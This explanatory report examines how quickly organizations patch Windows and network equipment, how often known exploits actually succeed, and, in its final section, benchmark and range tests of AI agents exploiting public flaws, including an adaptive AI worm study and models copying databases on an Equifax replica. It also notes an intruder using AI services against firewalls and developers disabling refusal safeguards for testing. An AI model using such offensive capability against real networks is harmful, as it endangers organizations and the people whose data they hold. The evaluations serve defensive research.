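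Which team is safer depends on the attacker. An attacker who wants to hit as many machines as possible in the first week would do best against team A. After two months, an attacker who needs only one vulnerable machine would find none in team A but about 54 among team C's 400. A team that patches every machine on a fixed date can therefore be safer in the long run than one that starts sooner but leaves some unpatched.

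Omelchenko is more critical of fixed dates, because the paper models attackers who adapt. They move towards whatever the defences cover least, and the defenders follow. If the attackers' remaining advantage is below a certain threshold, these shifts die out, and above it they grow. With an average wait of 30 days and another 15 for work such as testing and approval, the threshold is 2.767 for steady patching and 2.286 for patching every 60 days. The fixed dates therefore lower it by

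(2.767 − 2.286)/2.767 = 17.4%

Monthly patch dates lower it by 5.2%, and dates 15 days apart lower it by 1.3%. Many organizations divide their machines into groups and patch each group on a different day, but with monthly patching this only reduces the loss from 5.2% to 5.0%, because each machine still waits a month between patch dates.

These percentages are not probabilities of a break-in. The paper uses invented scores for the attackers' advantage and has no data from a real company, so it shows that the patching calendar could matter but not how much. Its formula also assumes that patches arrive at random times, but Microsoft releases most of its Windows fixes on a known Tuesday each month. A team that patches exactly a week after that Tuesday every month installs those fixes after seven days, while the formula gives a wait of 15 days when every machine is reached.

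The paper's practical advice is sound even without its model. An organization should report how often it patches and what share of its machines it reaches each time, and it should leave emergency patches out of the routine average. Otherwise, a few urgent fixes installed within two days can make the average look good while ordinary ones take months.

### PCs, servers and network equipment

Patching times also differ between types of machine in Qualys's comparison of 52 KEV flaws with the dates of their first known attacks. Attackers exploited 26 of these flaws before disclosure, including a Windows kernel flaw they were using 182 days beforehand.

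Qualys found that the average organization was slower than the attackers on 88% of these flaws, but it used the average time to close each flaw, which can be far above the median. SpoolFool, a flaw in Windows printing software, took a median of 13 days to close and an average of 62. If Qualys had used medians, defenders might have been faster than attackers on a few more of the 23 flaws first attacked after disclosure.

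The medians themselves vary widely, as these examples show:

| Flaw | First known attack | Median time to close | Average time to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follina, in a Windows support tool | 30 days before disclosure | 23 days | 55 days |
| Spring4Shell, in a framework for Java programs | 2 days before | 49 days | 266 days |
| WebLogic, server software for business applications | 71 days after | 125 days | 242 days |
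| Cisco IOS XE, on network equipment | 30 days before | 232 days | 263 days |
| ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs | 15 days before | 530 days | 459 days |

Qualys says median patch times for PCs and the programs on them were consistently under 14 days, but that claim looks too strong. Follina, at 23 days, is an exception, and WinRAR, a program for opening compressed files, is probably another. Qualys doesn't give a median for WinRAR, but organizations took an average of 137 days after disclosure to fix a flaw in it, and about 15% of the vulnerable machines still had the flaw a year later.

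Even so, companies clearly patch PCs faster than servers and network equipment. Most have tools that update PCs automatically, and a PC can restart overnight without disturbing anyone, whereas restarting a router may cut off a whole building. Qualys attributes the slow fixes on servers and network equipment to restricted maintenance times, limits on downtime and updates that administrators have to install by hand. Software companies also build Spring, the framework affected by Spring4Shell, into their own products, so a customer may have had to wait for a separate update to each one.

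Firewalls and other edge devices carry the most risk per flaw, according to Qualys. Attackers exploited most of the edge-device flaws Qualys studied before disclosure, so fast patching alone would not have kept them out.

### Half-lives in 2020

The gap between PCs and network equipment dates back to at least 2020, when the Cyentia Institute published *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 5*, which covered more than nine million machines at nearly 450 organizations. The half-life of vulnerabilities, meaning the time it took to fix half of them, was 36 days on Windows systems and 369 days on network appliances, a group that included printers as well as routers. Kenna Security (2020), which supplied the data, wrongly called these figures averages in its press release.

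A half-life is also a poor guide to the slowest machines. About 15% of Windows vulnerabilities were still unfixed after a year, according to the Cyentia Institute. If administrators had continued to fix half of the remaining vulnerabilities every 36 days, only about 0.1% would have been left.

On Windows machines, organizations fixed 68% of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products within the first month, but only 30% of those in other companies' products. Microsoft releases Windows updates every month and provides a standard way to install them, whereas many other programs need their own updater or an administrator's attention.

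The Cyentia Institute also compared versions of Windows, using data from the start of 2020. Vulnerabilities were fixed fastest on Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016, then among the newest versions, and slowest on Windows XP. On XP, Windows 2000 and Server 2003, which Microsoft no longer supported, half of the vulnerabilities stayed open for well over two years.

A lack of available patches explains much of this, but not all. Windows 7 and Server 2008 were in the middle, although Microsoft was still issuing security fixes for both throughout the period. Organizations apparently took longer to patch old versions even when patches existed. This fits the 2026 Lansweeper data, in which the remaining Windows 10 PCs probably had a large backlog of uninstalled patches before support ended.

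These half-lives are too old to use as estimates for 2026. They also cover all known vulnerabilities, not only exploited ones, so comparing 36 days with a recent KEV figure wouldn't show whether patching has become faster.

### Why some machines can't be upgraded

A patch changes some files in the installed version of Windows, while an upgrade replaces that version, so programs or equipment that worked with the old version may not work with the new one. The usual advice to replace unsupported Windows is sound, but following it can be expensive or risky.

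Old applications are a common obstacle to patching. The hospital teams that Dissanayake and colleagues observed had clinical programs that depended on outdated software. The teams could upgrade a program, retire it or pay for extended support, but all three were costly. Many of the programs supported critical medical services, so a failed upgrade could affect patients. Some cases took several months to resolve, partly because few employees had the experience to handle them.

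A hospital may not be free to choose which version of Windows its medical scanner runs. The manufacturer tests and certifies the scanner with a particular version, and a hospital that changes it may lose the manufacturer's support. To get a newer version without losing support, the hospital has to wait for an approved upgrade or buy a new scanner, even if the old one still produces good images.

Factories face a similar problem with industrial controllers, the small computers that operate valves, motors and robots. The program for configuring a controller may run only on an old version of Windows, and the company that wrote it may no longer exist. Upgrading can also require stopping production and testing the whole line again. A plant that shuts down once a year may have to keep the old version for another year if it doesn't upgrade during the shutdown.

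Other PCs lack the hardware for a newer version. Windows 11 officially requires a fairly recent processor and a security chip called TPM 2.0, so an organization may have to replace a PC that otherwise works well. This problem is easier to solve, because a new office PC costs far less than a new scanner. Judging by Lansweeper's data, the hardware requirements seem to affect few of healthcare's remaining Windows 10 machines. Old applications, certified devices and postponed projects probably explain more of them.

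### Protecting a machine without a patch

When a machine can't get a patch, or has to wait months for one, its owner can use compensating controls, which make the flaw harder to reach or limit what an attacker can do with it. Qualys recommends isolation and virtual patching for servers with slow patch cycles, but warns that they don't remove the flaw. If somebody later changes a firewall rule, the machine may be exposed again.

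Isolating a machine restricts which others can connect to it. Suppose the unsupported Windows Server 2012 R2 machine with the old accounting program has the invented file-sharing flaw, and only two PCs in the accounts department need its files. A firewall can block all other machines. An attacker who takes over a laptop in the sales department can't send the server the overlong message, but one who takes over either accounts PC still can, because the firewall has to let those PCs through. Isolation also doesn't stop malicious software that arrives on a USB stick, and it weakens over time if administrators add exceptions and never remove them.

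Virtual patching puts a filter in front of the machine to recognize and block attacks. For the file-sharing flaw, the filter could reject any message longer than the limit Microsoft's patch enforces. The accounts PCs could keep using the server normally, and the exploit would fail even if it came from one of them.

The filter has to read and interpret the traffic, so it may miss an attack inside an encrypted connection. It also needs a rule for each flaw, and an attacker may find a variation that the rule doesn't cover. It can't block an attack that takes place entirely on the machine, because the exploit never crosses the network, as in the earlier example in which an ordinary user of an office laptop becomes its administrator.

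An application allow-list specifies which programs may run on a machine, and Windows blocks all others. It suits a cash register or factory computer that runs the same few programs for years. The list takes far more work to maintain on an office PC, where people often need new software.

An allow-list can stop an attacker from starting ransomware or a password-stealing tool after breaking in, but it usually doesn't stop the break-in. In the file-sharing example, the attacker's commands run inside a Windows service that is already running and has to be on the list. From there, the attacker may be able to do a lot of damage with programs that come with Windows, such as the PowerShell command tool, unless the owner has restricted those too.

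The three controls work better together. On the accounting server, isolation would block connections from most of the network, the filter would check messages from the two permitted PCs, and the allow-list would limit what an attacker could run after getting past both. An attack using a new flaw in the file-sharing service could still get past the filter, and Microsoft would not patch the flaw.

Compensating controls also make the patching figures harder to interpret. Many scanners identify a flaw from the version of the installed software, so they report the accounting server as vulnerable whether or not an exploit could reach it. Qualys says only a fraction of high-priority flaws are exploitable when it tests them with the controls in place, but it sells the test and doesn't say how large the fraction is.

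## How often a known exploit works on a real network

A missing fix doesn't always let an attacker take over a machine. A firewall may block access to it, or the exploit may work only on a different version of the software. The patching data in the previous sections measure how often fixes are missing, and a missing fix is only one of the conditions for a successful attack.

Some security companies test their customers' networks by running real exploits on them, with permission. One of them, Horizon3.ai, exploited flaws that already had CVE numbers almost 100,000 times in 2024. But none of the tests described below gives a success rate for a representative sample of organizations, and most of the published results include the number of successes but not the number of failures.

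### Five conditions for a successful attack

Qualys contrasts scanning by version number with exploit-based confirmation, in which testing software carries out the attack in a safe form and records whether it worked. If a PC still had October's version of the Windows file-sharing component, a version-based scanner would report the invented flaw that Microsoft patched in November. For the exploit to work on that PC, five conditions have to hold:

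1. The vulnerable component is present.
2. The fix is missing, or somebody installed it but hasn't restarted the PC.
3. The attacker can reach the file-sharing service, so it has to be running with no firewall in between.
4. The exploit suits the machine. An exploit for a memory error may work on one version of Windows and only crash another.
5. No security control stops the attack, such as a filter that rejects overlong messages.

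A version-based scanner checks the first two and can get them wrong. Some Linux suppliers add a security fix to an old program without changing its main version number, so a scanner may report a flaw that has already been fixed. Scanners can also miss flaws. In March 2017 the credit bureau Equifax learned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for web applications, and scanned its systems, but the scan didn't find the vulnerable web portal. Attackers used the flaw to enter through that portal in May and stole personal data on more than 145 million people. The US Government Accountability Office reported that Equifax had also sent its internal notice about the patch to an outdated mailing list.

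Running the exploit gives better evidence, but only a success is conclusive. If the exploit fails, an attacker with a different version of it might still get in.

A working exploit also has to exist. Of the 48,172 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, Qualys counted 357, or 0.74%, that met three conditions: attackers could exploit them remotely, attackers were already exploiting them, and working demonstration code existed. In 2022 it counted 131. Because these counts include only flaws that met all three conditions, the total number with working code must be higher. An attacker who is already inside a network may also benefit from flaws that can't be exploited remotely.

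### The chance on one machine

The chance that an exploit works on a given machine is the product of the chances of the five conditions, each calculated only for machines that meet the earlier ones:

P(works) = P(present) × P(unpatched | present) × P(reachable | unpatched) × P(suits | reachable) × P(not blocked | suits)

The vertical bar means "given that". Only the first two factors have good published measurements:

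| Condition | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| Component present | Software inventories, such as Lansweeper's counts of Windows versions |
| Fix missing | Qualys's survival curves, with 35% of KEV instances open after four weeks |
| Attacker can reach it | Internet scans for exposed machines, but little for machines inside a network |
| Exploit suits it | Counts of successful exploits, without the failures |
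| No control stops it | Qualys's confirmation tests, but without published percentages |

Suppose every PC in a company has the file-sharing component, and 35% still lack the fix after four weeks. If the attacker can reach half of those, the exploit suits 80% of the ones in reach and controls fail to stop it on 70% of the rest, then

P(works) = 1 × 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 9.8%

The last three numbers are invented. If each could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, the result could be from 0.9% to 26%. Better patching data would barely narrow that range, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from those three numbers.

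The conditions also affect one another, so a figure for all machines can be badly wrong for unpatched ones. Suppose a security program that would stop the exploit runs on 90% of a company's PCs but on only half of the unpatched ones, because administrators have neglected those PCs in both respects. An unpatched PC then has a 50% chance of lacking the program, five times the 10% that the company-wide figure suggests. The error can also go the other way, because owners sometimes isolate servers they can't patch, which makes those servers harder to reach than ordinary ones.

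### From one machine to a network

An attacker who needs a single foothold can try many machines. Suppose the flaw affected 50 machines in an organization and 9% of them remain open. If each machine's status were independent of the others, the chance that at least one is open would be

1 − 0.91⁵⁰ = 99%

Real machines aren't independent, because the same team, budget and update tools serve all 50. Some organizations therefore leave many machines open while others leave none. If organization i leaves a share qᵢ of its machines open, the chance of finding an open machine in a randomly chosen organization is the average of 1 − (1 − qᵢ)⁵⁰ over all organizations. Clustering always lowers this average, since an organization with 20 open machines counts only once. Each row below has the same overall share of open machines, 9%:

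| How the open machines are spread | Organizations with at least one |
|---|---|
| Every organization leaves 9% open, at random | 99% |
| One organization in five leaves 40% open, the others 1.25% | 57% |
| Nine organizations in 100 patch nothing, the others patch everything | 9% |

Real organizations seem to fall between the first and last rows. Cyentia's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* covers more than 16,500 tests by the company Cobalt. The best teams resolved half of their high-risk findings in 10 days, while the slowest 10% took 249 days. Both groups began with about the same share of high-risk findings, so most of the difference arose after the tests. The findings include more than missing patches, but an organization that takes eight months to act on a tester's report is unlikely to install updates quickly.

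Verizon's patching data measure this step directly. Each case is one KEV flaw in one organization, and in 74% of the 2025 cases at least one machine was still vulnerable. That is well below 99%, but clustering may not be the only reason, because the number of affected machines varied widely between organizations.

An open machine still has to meet the other conditions. Suppose the exploit works on 20% of open machines. Each of the 50 machines then has a 0.09 × 0.2 = 1.8% chance of being exploitable, and if the machines are independent, the chance that the exploit works on at least one is 1 − 0.982⁵⁰, or 60%. But one control often protects a whole network. If the 20% comes from one firewall setting that is wrong in a fifth of organizations, the exploit works on at least one machine in only about 20% of organizations. Trying all 50 machines then gains the attacker very little over trying a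 few open ones.

### Many flaws, some of them little use for breaking in

Attackers can also try more than one flaw. The median organization in Verizon's data had 16 KEV flaws, and if 74% of them were open somewhere, an attacker would have about 12 to try. If each had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. At 1% per flaw it would be 11%, and at 20% it would be 93%.

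Many listed flaws don't let anybody into a machine over the network, however. A good example comes from the teams that test the defences of US ports and shipping companies. They found 190 KEV flaws in 2024, according to Coast Guard Cyber Command's *CTIME 2024*, and these were the five they detected most often:

| Flaw | Organizations | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2013-3900 | 10 | Adding code to a signed program without breaking the signature |
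| CVE-2023-44487 | 8 | Overloading a web server |
| CVE-2024-21338 | 5 | Moving from administrator rights into the Windows kernel |
| CVE-2024-21412 | 5 | Avoiding a Windows warning about a downloaded file |
| CVE-2024-21351 | 5 | Avoiding a similar warning |

None of the five flaws would give an outsider control of a machine without some other step. A tool that tried all five against a network from outside could at most knock some web servers offline. The flaws can still be useful in a longer attack, and attackers have used the two warning flaws to make malicious downloads look harmless.

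A PC with every Windows update can still have the first flaw, and so be counted as vulnerable. Microsoft issued a stricter signature check for the flaw in 2013 but left it off by default because it can cause problems with legitimate programs. The PC stays vulnerable until an administrator turns the check on.

The U.S. Coast Guard carried out 42 of these missions in 2024. If each was at a different organization, even the most common KEV flaw was found at only about a quarter of the organizations.

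### Exploits run on customers' networks

Horizon3.ai sells NodeZero, a program that automatically attacks a customer's live network and records what it takes over. Horizon3.ai's *The State of Cybersecurity in 2025* (2025) reports that in more than 50,000 tests in 2024, NodeZero exploited 229 different CVEs a total of 99,924 times. About a quarter of those CVEs (59) were not in CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities known to be exploited.

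Each success means that all five conditions held, so these results confirm that many organizations have flaws an attacker can use. But they don't give a success rate, because Horizon3.ai doesn't say how many machines NodeZero tried or how often an exploit failed. It also doesn't say how many tests had at least one success, so the average of about two successful exploits per test could mean two in every test or 100 in one test out of 50.

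The company also reports that NodeZero compromised 415,315 machines in the same tests. Even if every successful exploit gave it a different machine, known flaws would directly account for at most 24% of them. It must have compromised most of the machines in other ways, such as by using stolen passwords or insecure settings, although an exploit on one machine may have supplied the password for many more.

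NodeZero gained control of the system that manages an organization's accounts (a domain compromise) 3,293 times, or in at most one test in 15. A working exploit on one machine often isn't enough to take over the whole network. NodeZero also recorded only 206 perimeter breaches, so most tests probably began inside the network, where an attacker can reach far more services than from the internet.

The tests include repeat visits to the same customers, which lowers the number of flaws left to find. At one American materials company, the first NodeZero test in May 2024 took over 84 machines and the follow-up took over 13, after the company had fixed many of the weaknesses. The first test of each customer would say more about ordinary networks. According to Horizon3.ai's *The Top 10 CVEs NodeZero Exploited So Far in 2025* (2025), many of the flaws in this list turned up when a new customer ran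 the program for the first time:

| Flaw | Year of CVE | Times exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Smart Install | 2018 | 9,526 |
| Cisco IOS XE web interface | 2023 | 8,952 |
| Ghostcat, in the Tomcat web server | 2020 | 3,911 |
| PAN-OS, on Palo Alto Networks firewalls | 2025 | 3,801 |
| ActiveMQ | 2023 | 3,656 |
| EternalBlue, in Windows file sharing | 2017 | 3,585 |
| PrintNightmare, in Windows printing | 2021 | 3,478 |
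| BlueKeep, in Windows Remote Desktop | 2019 | 2,649 |
| Apache HTTP Server | 2021 | 1,021 |
| Active Directory account names | 2021 | 892 |

More than half of these 41,471 successes were on network equipment, and about a quarter were on Windows systems. This fits the patching times in the previous section. The top five include the Cisco IOS XE and ActiveMQ flaws, which organizations in Qualys's data were especially slow to fix.

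The ranking also depends on which exploits the testers chose to try. Horizon3.ai adds an exploit to NodeZero if it expects the flaw to be easy to exploit and harmful, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well the average public exploit would work. Exploits that often crash their targets are a poor choice for testing a live network, even if a criminal would be willing to use them.

### How common EternalBlue still is

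EternalBlue attacks an old version of the Windows file-sharing protocol and gives the attacker full control of the machine. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and two months later a self-spreading program called WannaCry used the flaw to infect computers around the world. An organization still vulnerable to EternalBlue has missed, or couldn't use, a well-known patch.

The best available percentages come from Vonahi Security, whose vPenTest software also attacks networks automatically. *Network Pentest Findings* (2025), an article the company contributed to The Hacker News, covers more than 10,000 internal tests in 2024. It lists an "occurrence" of 4.5% for EternalBlue, 4.4% for BlueKeep and 24.9% for outdated Windows systems.

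Three weaknesses in how computers look up one another's names had occurrences of 65.5% to 78.2%. The article that gives these figures doesn't define "occurrence", but it probably means the share of tests in which a weakness was found. Help Net Security's *Automated network pentesting uncovers what traditional tests missed* says the same three appeared in more than half of all assessments in a later Vonahi report, which covers more than 50,000 tests. EternalBlue and BlueKeep still turned up in those tests, but the Help Net Security article gives no percentages for either.

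On this reading, about one test in 22 found EternalBlue, but the share of organizations that had it could be quite different. Vonahi also ran more than 10,000 tests in 2023, and they covered just over 1,200 organizations, or about eight tests each, according to Vonahi Security's *Top 10 Critical Pentest Findings 2024* (2024). Assume the ratio was the same in 2024. If every organization with the flaw left it in place all year, 4.5% of organizations had it. If they all fixed it straight after their first test, it would appear in only one of their eight tests, and as many as 36% of organizations would have had it at the start. The true figure is probably much nearer 4.5%, since many customers would have had a first test and fixed the flaw in an earlier year.

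Horizon3.ai's count is compatible with Vonahi's. If NodeZero ran about 50,000 tests in the period covered by its 2025 list, EternalBlue worked in at most 7% of them, and in fewer if some networks had several vulnerable machines. The list covers only part of the year, so NodeZero could have run fewer tests, which would raise the 7% maximum. The two companies may also be counting different things, because NodeZero ran the exploit, but Vonahi doesn't say whether vPenTest ran it or only checked for the missing patch.

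Vonahi's tests found outdated Windows much more often than EternalBlue. Even if every test that found EternalBlue also found outdated Windows, at least 82% of the tests with outdated Windows did not find EternalBlue. One reason is that Microsoft also patched this flaw in several old versions, including an emergency fix for Windows XP three years after its support ended. A machine that stopped getting updates in 2020 may have all the fixes up to then, in which case an attacker would need an exploit for a newer flaw.

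### Why penetration testers often use passwords instead

In a penetration test, an organization hires people to break into its systems and report how they did it. The results are a poor guide to how often exploits work, because testers usually take the easiest route, which is often a password.

CISA tests organizations that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) gives a "success rate" of 41.28% for valid accounts, which means logging in with a real user's credentials. Links in deceptive emails come second at 26.30%. The rate for exploiting an internet-facing application is below 10%.

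These figures are shares of successful intrusions, not success rates, since the percentages for all the ways of getting in add up to 100. Cybersecurity Dive correctly reads the first one as two in five successful intrusions. An exploit that worked on the only attempt CISA's testers made would count the same as one that worked once in 50 attempts. The figures cover 145 assessments, while CISA's announcement of the results gives 143.

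Testers in other studies also favored passwords and careless settings. The Coast Guard's teams got into 53% of their targets after tricking employees into giving them information, and they found unchanged factory-set passwords at 71% of organizations. TechTarget's *Top 10 vulnerabilities attackers exploited most in 2025* (2026) summarizes more than 250 tests at over 150 organizations. Bad configurations made up 58% of the weaknesses those testers found.

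These results don't show that known exploits rarely work. A tester who gets a password on the first morning has no reason to try an exploit, so the report contains no evidence about whether one would have worked. Testers may also avoid exploits for fear of crashing a live server. To measure success rates, they would have to try the exploits anyway and record the failures.

When testers do exploit software, they usually use a known flaw. Rapid7 (2018) found only one reported use of a zero-day in an earlier collection of penetration tests, and that attack also needed other flaws to succeed.

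### Why breach statistics don't give a success rate either

Real attackers rely on exploits more than CISA's testers do. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, and by using stolen or guessed credentials in 13%. The share that began with an exploit ranged from 20% in healthcare to 38% in manufacturing.

The main reason for the difference may be how attackers choose their victims. CISA's testers have to get into a particular organization, while a criminal group with an exploit for one firewall can search the internet for that firewall and attack whoever has it. Such a group could break into hundreds of companies even if its exploit would fail at 99% of companies chosen at random. Verizon's figure also includes zero-days, which aren't evidence of how well exploits work once they are known.

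Counts of attempted attacks don't separate the failures from the successes. Three of the most heavily attacked flaws of 2025 dated from 2017, 2021 and 2025, according to Cisco Talos' *Year in Review vulnerabilities old and new and something React2*. The oldest was in PHPUnit, a tool for testing web software. Attackers presumably still find some vulnerable machines, or they would drop the exploit. But an automated attempt takes almost no effort, so one success in a million might be enough to keep them trying.

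Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure. In July 2024, attackers entered a US federal agency through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing maps, 11 days after the flaw was disclosed. The agency didn't notice for three weeks, according to BeyondMachines' *CISA provides details of federal agency network attack through GeoServer vulnerability*. Installing the patch on day 14, which many organizations would consider prompt, would have been three days too late to prevent the break-in.

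### WannaCry as an accidental test

WannaCry came closer than any of these tests to trying one exploit on a whole population of organizations. It spread by itself, so nobody had selected the victims for their interest in security testing. The UK's National Audit Office found that it infected about 35 of the 236 hospital and other trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS), or roughly 15%. More than 40 others were disrupted without being infected, for example because they shut down their email as a precaution. According to the NHS's technology agency, all the infected organizations had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems.

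Microsoft's patch was two months old when WannaCry struck. Large hospital trusts have thousands of computers, so if machines had missed the patch independently of one another, nearly every trust would have had some vulnerable machines. Yet most trusts were not infected. Some had probably patched well, but others must have had unpatched machines that WannaCry never reached. The auditors noted that managing internet-facing firewalls better would have protected organizations even without the patch.

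The 15% is probably lower than a determined attacker would have achieved. A security researcher triggered WannaCry's "kill switch" on the first evening, which stopped most of the spread. WannaCry also couldn't adapt when something blocked it. A person could have used a deceptive email to get onto one employee's PC, then used EternalBlue from there. But the figure comes from one country's health service in 2017, so it can't serve as an estimate for businesses in 2026.

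A study could avoid these problems by choosing organizations at random and setting a list of public exploits and a starting point in advance. Testers would then try every exploit on every machine they could reach and, when an exploit failed, record which of the five conditions wasn't met. But few organizations chosen at random would agree to this, and those that did would probably have better security than the rest.

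Horizon3.ai and Vonahi could publish three figures from customers' first tests, using records they presumably already have. These are the number of machines with a given flaw, the number on which the exploit worked and the share of organizations with at least one success. This would replace a total of 99,924 successes with a success rate, though only for organizations that had paid for a test.

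## What AI agents have done with public exploits

AI agents have exploited known flaws on unpatched test machines since at least 2024. In November 2026, an OpenAI model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to take over a test network that was only two or three monthly updates behind. Results from live networks are more mixed. In early 2026, an intruder who relied on commercial AI services got into more than 600 firewalls through weak passwords, but repeatedly failed to exploit patched services.

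An agent can affect only some of the five conditions for a successful attack. It can't bring back a flaw that a patch has removed, but it may be able to rewrite an exploit that only crashes a machine, or find a variation of a blocked attack that gets past the filter. Tests of AI agents differ in how many of these conditions the designers set in advance.

### Exploits for single programs

In the simplest tests, researchers install a vulnerable version of a program, tell an agent about the flaw and ask it to write a working exploit. The program is certain to be present, unpatched and reachable, so the success rate mainly measures how often the agent can write an exploit that works against it.

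*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports an early test of an AI agent on 15 "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that are already public, usually with a patch. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had their CVE descriptions and one (7%) when it did not. It was therefore much better at using a published flaw than at finding one. The set was small, though, and included no Windows flaws because the researchers excluded closed-source software.

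Success rates were much lower in *CVE-Bench* (2025), which tested agents on web applications. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o exploited up to 25% of the flaws with a description and up to 13% without one. *CVE-Bench* calls the second case the "zero-day setting", although the flaws were public and had CVE numbers. GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4, so the drop from 87% to 25% probably comes from the choice of flaws. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a more elaborate system, in which several agents work together to turn a CVE entry into a verifiable exploit.

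*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tests an experimental worm that, unlike WannaCry, uses a language model to write attack code for whatever flaws it finds. These were its results by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw or attack | Detected | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Local privilege escalation | 94.1% | 72% |
| Service exploits | 87.1% | 63% |
| Credential attacks | 81.2% | 34% to 49% |
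| Windows privilege escalation | 76.5% | 34% to 49% |
| Web exploits | 73.5% | 34% to 49% |

Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a machine, as with the earlier laptop flaw that turned an ordinary user into an administrator. If the second column counts only flaws that the worm had detected, the worm succeeded at both stages for 26% to 37% of the Windows flaws (0.765 × 0.34 and 0.765 × 0.49).

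The worm exploited 52% of flaws with CVE numbers and 55% of weaknesses without them, for which it had no public exploit. A CVE number seems to have helped the worm very little once it had found the flaw, although the flaws with CVE numbers may have been harder to exploit.

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) started their agents at a later stage, giving them an input that triggers a flaw and asking for a working exploit. The attacker in the invented file-sharing example reaches this stage after crashing an unpatched computer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the benchmark's tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. The companies had disabled the safeguards that normally make their models refuse such requests. Wang and colleagues still call exploitation "challenging" and describe the share of flaws the models exploited as only "non-trivial".

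### From a patch to an exploit

*ExploitGym* doesn't require agents to locate the flaw, but *CyberBinGym* (2026) tests whether they can do so by patch diffing. Each agent gets the old and corrected versions of a program in machine code, and has to compare them to find the flaw and then exploit the old version.

The agents Codex, Claude and Kimi triggered a vulnerability in 64% to 88% of the tasks. Codex produced a complete exploit in 20% of tasks, Claude in 6% and Kimi in none. The agents were better at finding the flaw than at exploiting it, and finding it is often the slowest part for a human attacker.

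To see how much the patch helped, the researchers also ran Codex on 20 of the tasks without the corrected version. It completed two exploits, compared with five when it had both versions. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the researchers' review of the agents' work gives better evidence that the patch was useful. Sometimes the corrected version led an agent straight to a flaw it could exploit. In other cases it helped the agent drop an unsuitable first find and look for another vulnerability in the old version.

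The 20% success rate is probably too high for programs in normal use. Compilers can add standard protections that, for example, detect overwritten memory or make it harder to predict where code is loaded. With these protections on, Codex solved only two of the 20 tasks it had solved without them. Its success rate across all of the roughly 100 tasks would then be close to 2%, assuming it would not have solved any of the others.

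Even 2% could matter to an attacker who can choose among many patches. Microsoft fixed 173 vulnerabilities in October 2025, and 2% of those would be three or four. This is only an illustration, because the test used Linux protections, and Windows flaws may be easier or harder for an agent to exploit.

### The Equifax replica

An attacker on a network also has to find the vulnerable machine and get from there to something valuable. In 2025, Anthropic described tests of six language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. On their own, none of the models completed a multistage attack on any network. With Incalmo, a toolkit that handles the technical details of carrying out high-level commands, models succeeded on nine of the ten.

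One of the networks was a replica of Equifax's, including the Apache Struts flaw that attackers used in 2017. Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied the data from all 48 databases when it used Incalmo. When it had only ordinary command-line tools, it searched the attacking computer and stopped without scanning the target network.

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete the attack without Incalmo. The model recognized the Struts application, recalled the CVE and wrote a working exploit itself. It then found login keys stored on the web server and used them to copy data from at least two databases.

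Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Without the toolkit, the model also made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in this round. The simulation had no active defences. The flaw was famous and dated from 2017, so the model had probably seen many descriptions of it in training.

The missing patch mattered only for the first step. If the designers had patched the web server, this exploit would have failed. But once the model had the login keys, it didn't need an exploit for the databases, and the keys would have worked even on fully patched database servers.

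### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, builds larger ranges. AISI describes them as networks in which experts have arranged vulnerabilities into a chain that starts once the attacker has access to the network. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

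Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The models were still making progress near the limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so a higher limit would probably have helped.

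AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had also finished it in 3 of 10, so the newer version's higher score could be luck. But the newer version also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it, so some of the improvement is probably real. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial network, although the earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office part of it.

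Neither announcement gives the machines' patch levels, so it isn't clear how many of the 32 steps depended on missing fixes and how many on passwords or insecure settings. The networks had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access to them.

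### Zero Energy

AISI then built Zero Energy, a Windows network with no deliberately planted flaws. It simulates a company that does sensitive research and has separate account management systems for its corporate, management and research divisions. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run endpoint protection, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

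Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but had no login for the network. To succeed, it had to recover the hash of the research division's Administrator password. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it in place of the password.

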